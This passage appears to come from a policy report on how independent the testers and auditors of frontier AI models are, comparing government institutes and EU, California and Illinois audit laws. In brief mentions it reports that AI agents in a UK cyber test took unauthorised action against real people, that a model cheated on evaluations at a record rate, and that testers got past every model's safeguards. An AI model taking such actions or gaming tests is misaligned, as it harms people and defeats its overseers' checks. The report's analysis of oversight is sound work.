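The Associated Press put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year and AISI's at about eight times that. Transformer put the US centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million government loan, and AISI's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

| | US centre | UK institute |
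|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $10 million a year, or $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |
| Appointment and dismissal | The White House removed a director after four days | Ministers can choose its chair, but civil service rules give most staff some protection from political dismissal |
| Legal right of access to models | None; it relies on voluntary agreements | None; it relies on memorandums and partnerships |
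| Freedom to publish | Officials told it to stop publishing model assessments in June 2026 | It publishes critical findings regularly, but no law appears to guarantee that ministers will let it continue |

The UK institute's advantage in the last row therefore depends partly on political habit, and a future government could treat it as the White House has treated the US centre. AISI's funding gives it some practical independence, because a tester with more staff can check more of what a lab tells it. Judging by its recent fundraising, METR, a private nonprofit, may now have more to spend on testing than the US government's centre.

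### Do government testers report more critically?

UK AISI and private evaluators both publish bad news. After testing more than 30 leading models, UK AISI reported that it could still get past the safeguards of every one, according to MLex. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. METR, a private evaluator, reported GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating even though OpenAI had to approve the post.

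The documents that labs publish alongside new models allow a rough comparison of the two governments' institutes. Transformer points out that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US centre. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so public funding can't explain the difference. AISI's larger staff probably helps, and the labs may also have left out some of the US centre's findings.

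These examples don't show that government testers are more critical than private ones. A fair comparison would require both to test the same model on the same terms, as it would for evaluators with different donors.

Bank supervision provides better evidence on how a government's interests affect its examiners. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied US banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The turns followed a fixed schedule, so federal examiners weren't simply getting the worse banks. Bank failures were more common where state examiners were more lenient.

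Agarwal and colleagues linked that leniency to state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their more limited resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks because they hoped to work for them later.

If AI testing works similarly, a government's economic stake in the labs may matter more than its testers' career plans. That would be a particular concern in the US, home to most of the leading labs. Joint testing with another country could help, but only where the two governments want different things. Neither government had much reason to dislike the finding by the US centre and AISI that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models.

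## What independence do laws and official accords require of AI auditors?

Governments can also leave testing to private auditors and regulate who may do it. Under most of these rules, an auditor checks whether a company follows the law or its own safety framework, the document that explains how the company will handle severe risks. By December 2026, the European Union, California and Illinois had such rules, and members of Congress had proposed stricter ones. Most of the rules let the company choose and pay its auditor, but they differ in which other ties they forbid.

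| Rule | Who must be independent of whom | Ties barred or disclosed | Who checks, and the penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Certifiers of high-risk systems, from the developer, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | Bars design work, and consulting that could compromise judgment | National authorities can withdraw a certifier's status; fines reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Certifiers since August 2025; duties on high-risk systems start later |
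| EU AI Act, Article 68 | Scientific panel members, from any AI provider | Members publish declarations of interests | The Commission's AI Office manages conflicts; the article sets no penalty | Since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators, from the lab | Bars financial, operational and management dependence | The AI Office; the Commission can fine a lab for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the code alone | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
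| California SB 813 | Officially designated auditors, from the assessed company | Bars result-based pay and management dependence; allows market-rate fees | A state agency can suspend or end the designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; companies needn't use these auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors, from the audited company | Bars ties likely to impair independence, self-review and job talks during an audit; allows reasonable fees | The same agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |
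| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor and large developer, from each other | Bars financial interests and result-based pay; auditors disclose staff conflicts | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from the developer, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifiers, from the AI industry; other auditors, from the lab | Verifiers report their funding; auditors and labs can't have financial interests in each other | The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence | Not law |
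| White House Accord | External auditors; the required independence is apparently undefined | Apparently none specified | No legal penalty | Signatories hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

### Certifiers of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, such as those that identify people by their faces or screen job applicants. Most developers of these systems can check their own compliance, but a few may need approval from a private certifier, called a notified body, before they can sell the system. The developer can generally choose any qualified notified body and pays its fees.

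Article 31 requires the notified body to be independent of the developer, its competitors and other businesses with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also can't do work that might conflict with their independence of judgment, particularly consulting.

Article 31's rule on competitors is stricter than AEF-1's, which only requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. If Goodfire wanted to certify an OpenAI product as a notified body, it might have to show that Anthropic's small investment didn't compromise its independence. But Article 31 sets no cooling-off period, so an assessor could apparently certify a former employer's product soon after leaving, unless the general duty of impartiality prevented it.

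### What TÜV Rheinland missed

A formally independent certifier can miss serious fraud, as a breast implant scandal showed. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), and certified its quality system while PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Roughly 300,000 or more women had received the implants, and a French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

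TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine manufacturers' records, but had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested a device might break the rules. French and German courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and the company said PIP had deceived it too.

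PIP's fees may have discouraged TÜV Rheinland from asking harder questions. But a government-salaried inspector who announced every visit and never tested an implant could also have missed the fraud.

The EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit to a manufacturer at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a developer's quality system and lets the notified body run extra tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits. An AI developer could do what PIP did and submit one version of a system while selling another. An auditor might catch this by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the two versions.

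### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. Notified bodies don't routinely certify these models. The scientific panel created by Article 68 advises the AI Office and can warn it about a model that may pose a risk across the EU. Such a warning can lead the Commission to evaluate the model.

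Besides being independent of every AI provider, panel members can't take instructions from anyone and must publish declarations of interests.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test a model, and in March 2026 it published draft rules for such tests. Uuk (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He welcomed a power to make developers switch off logging that could track the testers. Evaluators who work on a lab's own laptops often lack that protection.

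Uuk thought the draft's independence criteria were too weak. They look back 12 months and cover shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts. The Commission only has to take them into account, and they leave out research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards. Experts wouldn't have to declare conflicts of interest, although scientific panel members do. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the EU's food safety agency asks about interests from the past five years.

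But Uuk would let experts come straight from the labs until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified. After that, experts would be excluded if they had a conflict involving any developer of general-purpose models in the previous 12 months. Both before and after that date, experts would have to give up current ties and wait 12 months after their appointment before joining a developer. This wait would reduce the temptation to please a future employer without disqualifying people who have the right experience now, though it might discourage some from applying.

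A voluntary code of practice covers the evaluators that labs hire themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise that, in addition to doing their own testing, they will have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose risks across the EU. An independent evaluator must not depend on the lab financially, operationally or for its management, and the lab must not control its conclusions. On a strict reading, an evaluator that got most of its income from one lab would not qualify as independent, while one that charged an occasional fee might.

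The code lets a lab go without an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable model already assessed, or if the lab searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could tempt a lab to search half-heartedly. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a suitable search, and a lab that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

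### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework in his bill voluntary, and no company has to hire one of these auditors.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. An auditor can accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but its pay can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the auditor depends on the company in its operations or management.

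This wording resembles the EU code's but leaves out financial dependence. The law does require the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgment, but that is harder to establish than the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client. It does not explicitly ban auditors from owning shares in the company they audit or set a cooling-off period, though the agency could add both. The working groups that will advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so the labs will help write the rules for their own auditors.

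The final law made a favourable audit less useful to developers in court than an early version would have. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under the early version, if someone sued over an injury or property damage and a certifier had approved the model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Labs would then have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the enacted text, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

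AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This requirement probably doesn't cover most of the testing METR and Apollo Research do now, because labs arrange it voluntarily.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie. The general wording could cover shares, a large consulting contract or a close friendship, but someone would have to decide when each was serious enough to count.

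AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing anything they materially helped to design, build or run for the company. Goodfire, for example, couldn't audit a monitoring system it had installed at OpenAI, but it might still be able to audit something else there. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act goes further, barring financial auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit.

The law also bars people working on a company's audit from seeking, discussing or accepting a job there. If this rule had applied to the METR team member with the Anthropic job offer, and the job talks had overlapped with the assessment, disclosure wouldn't have been enough to comply.

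An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company they audited. Legislators removed that requirement, so an auditor can start job talks with the company the day after finishing the audit. Former employees of the company have to wait 12 months before auditing it, but only if they had a material role in the subject of the audit.

Registration involves less vetting than licensing normally does. Auditors must describe their methods and list any certifications, but the law doesn't require the agency to approve their qualifications first. The agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem. AB 1405 itself sets no fine. Licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

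AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe in its report any material gaps in its access or evidence. Such disclosures would have been useful to readers of some voluntary AI assessments, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and no one is required to publish it.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that the California laws are only a first step towards audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

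### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory before California had finished setting up its system for auditors. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. From 1 January 2028, the law will require yearly audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

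The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a safety framework, among other duties, and assesses its internal controls. It doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. A company could therefore pass with a framework that met the law's requirements but set its danger thresholds too high.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditing firm that owned shares in the developer would presumably be barred, but it's less clear whether the ban covers an employee's shares, a donor's stake or years of free computing.

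The Act requires conflicts involving the auditor's staff to be disclosed in the report, but it does not require conflicted staff to be removed from the audit. It does not explicitly limit consulting for the lab, reviewing one's own work or moving between the two organisations.

The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the lab publishes under the Act, and to any other material it reasonably needs. For security, the lab can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents at the lab. The lab must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive redacted copies, so state officials may not see the evidence behind a disputed finding unless they obtain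 it another way.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, and the developer pays them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum for a first violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. The state also won't license auditors in advance, so the Attorney General might have to prove after an audit that the auditor wasn't independent.

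### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action beyond sending the bill to two committees.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require yearly audits of labs that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Auditors would check whether a lab followed its own framework. As in Illinois, neither the auditor nor the lab could have a financial interest in the other. For labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, licensed private verifiers would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The bill considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest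 verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

Applicants for a licence would have to demonstrate independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", not only from the lab they assess. Read literally, this requirement could exclude an evaluator funded by several labs, even if none provided much of its income. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules, which would have to cover verifiers' funding, staff and leaders.

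A strict interpretation could leave too few verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects verifiers to attract engineers who used to work at major AI companies. The department would therefore have to decide how soon after leaving those companies the engineers counted as independent.

The department's answer would matter more because, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill would also stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If the federal definition of independence were weak, states might not be able to impose a stronger one.

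### The White House Accord

The labs that signed the White House Accord need an external auditor by the end of 2026, well before the American laws take full effect. The Accord also provides for a board committee. The pledge is voluntary, so a company that ignored it could face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The Accord doesn't appear to define independence or state whether an auditor may own shares in the lab, sell it advice or employ people who recently worked there. It also doesn't seem to specify what the auditor must examine or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings.

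The board committee could make up for some of this. If it resembled the independent audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, executives couldn't easily replace an auditor for being critical. But if executives sat on it, the auditor might depend on the people whose work it was checking.

### Could auditors compete on leniency?

An auditor could own no shares in a lab, accept only a fixed fee and still win business by being easy to satisfy. A licence doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient if a lab can choose among several licensed auditors.

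Car owners in New York State have had a similar choice of which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers couldn't assign competitors at random, but the results are what one would expect if garages competed on leniency. State rules limited how much garages could charge, which left them fewer other ways to compete, whereas AI auditors could offer lower prices or better expertise.

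The Foundation for American Innovation sees competition as an advantage of the FRONTIER Act. It says each verifier would build a track record, so careful ones could earn a good reputation. A lab that needed to reassure insurers or large customers might then choose a strict verifier. But bad assessments hurt a verifier's record only after people discover them. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep a good record for years.

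As its main safeguard, the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved fell short of the required standard. A verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab failed to carry out. The department wouldn't have to wait for an accident, and expert panels would advise it on revoking licences. But verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

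California relies more on information from people who know the auditors. AB 1405 lets anyone report misconduct and protects auditors' employees who do so. SB 813 requires designated auditors to report relevant funding changes every year. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report, so a careless audit could at least damage that auditor's professional reputation. The EU can fine certifiers and withdraw their status. The experts the Commission appoints to test general-purpose models have the least reason to compete by being lenient, because the lab doesn't choose them.

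Neither California nor Illinois requires anyone to regularly repeat a sample of the audits, as the re-checkers did in Gujarat. California's agency could require this without a new law by using its power to write further regulations. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for ten years, so a second auditor would be able to check them.
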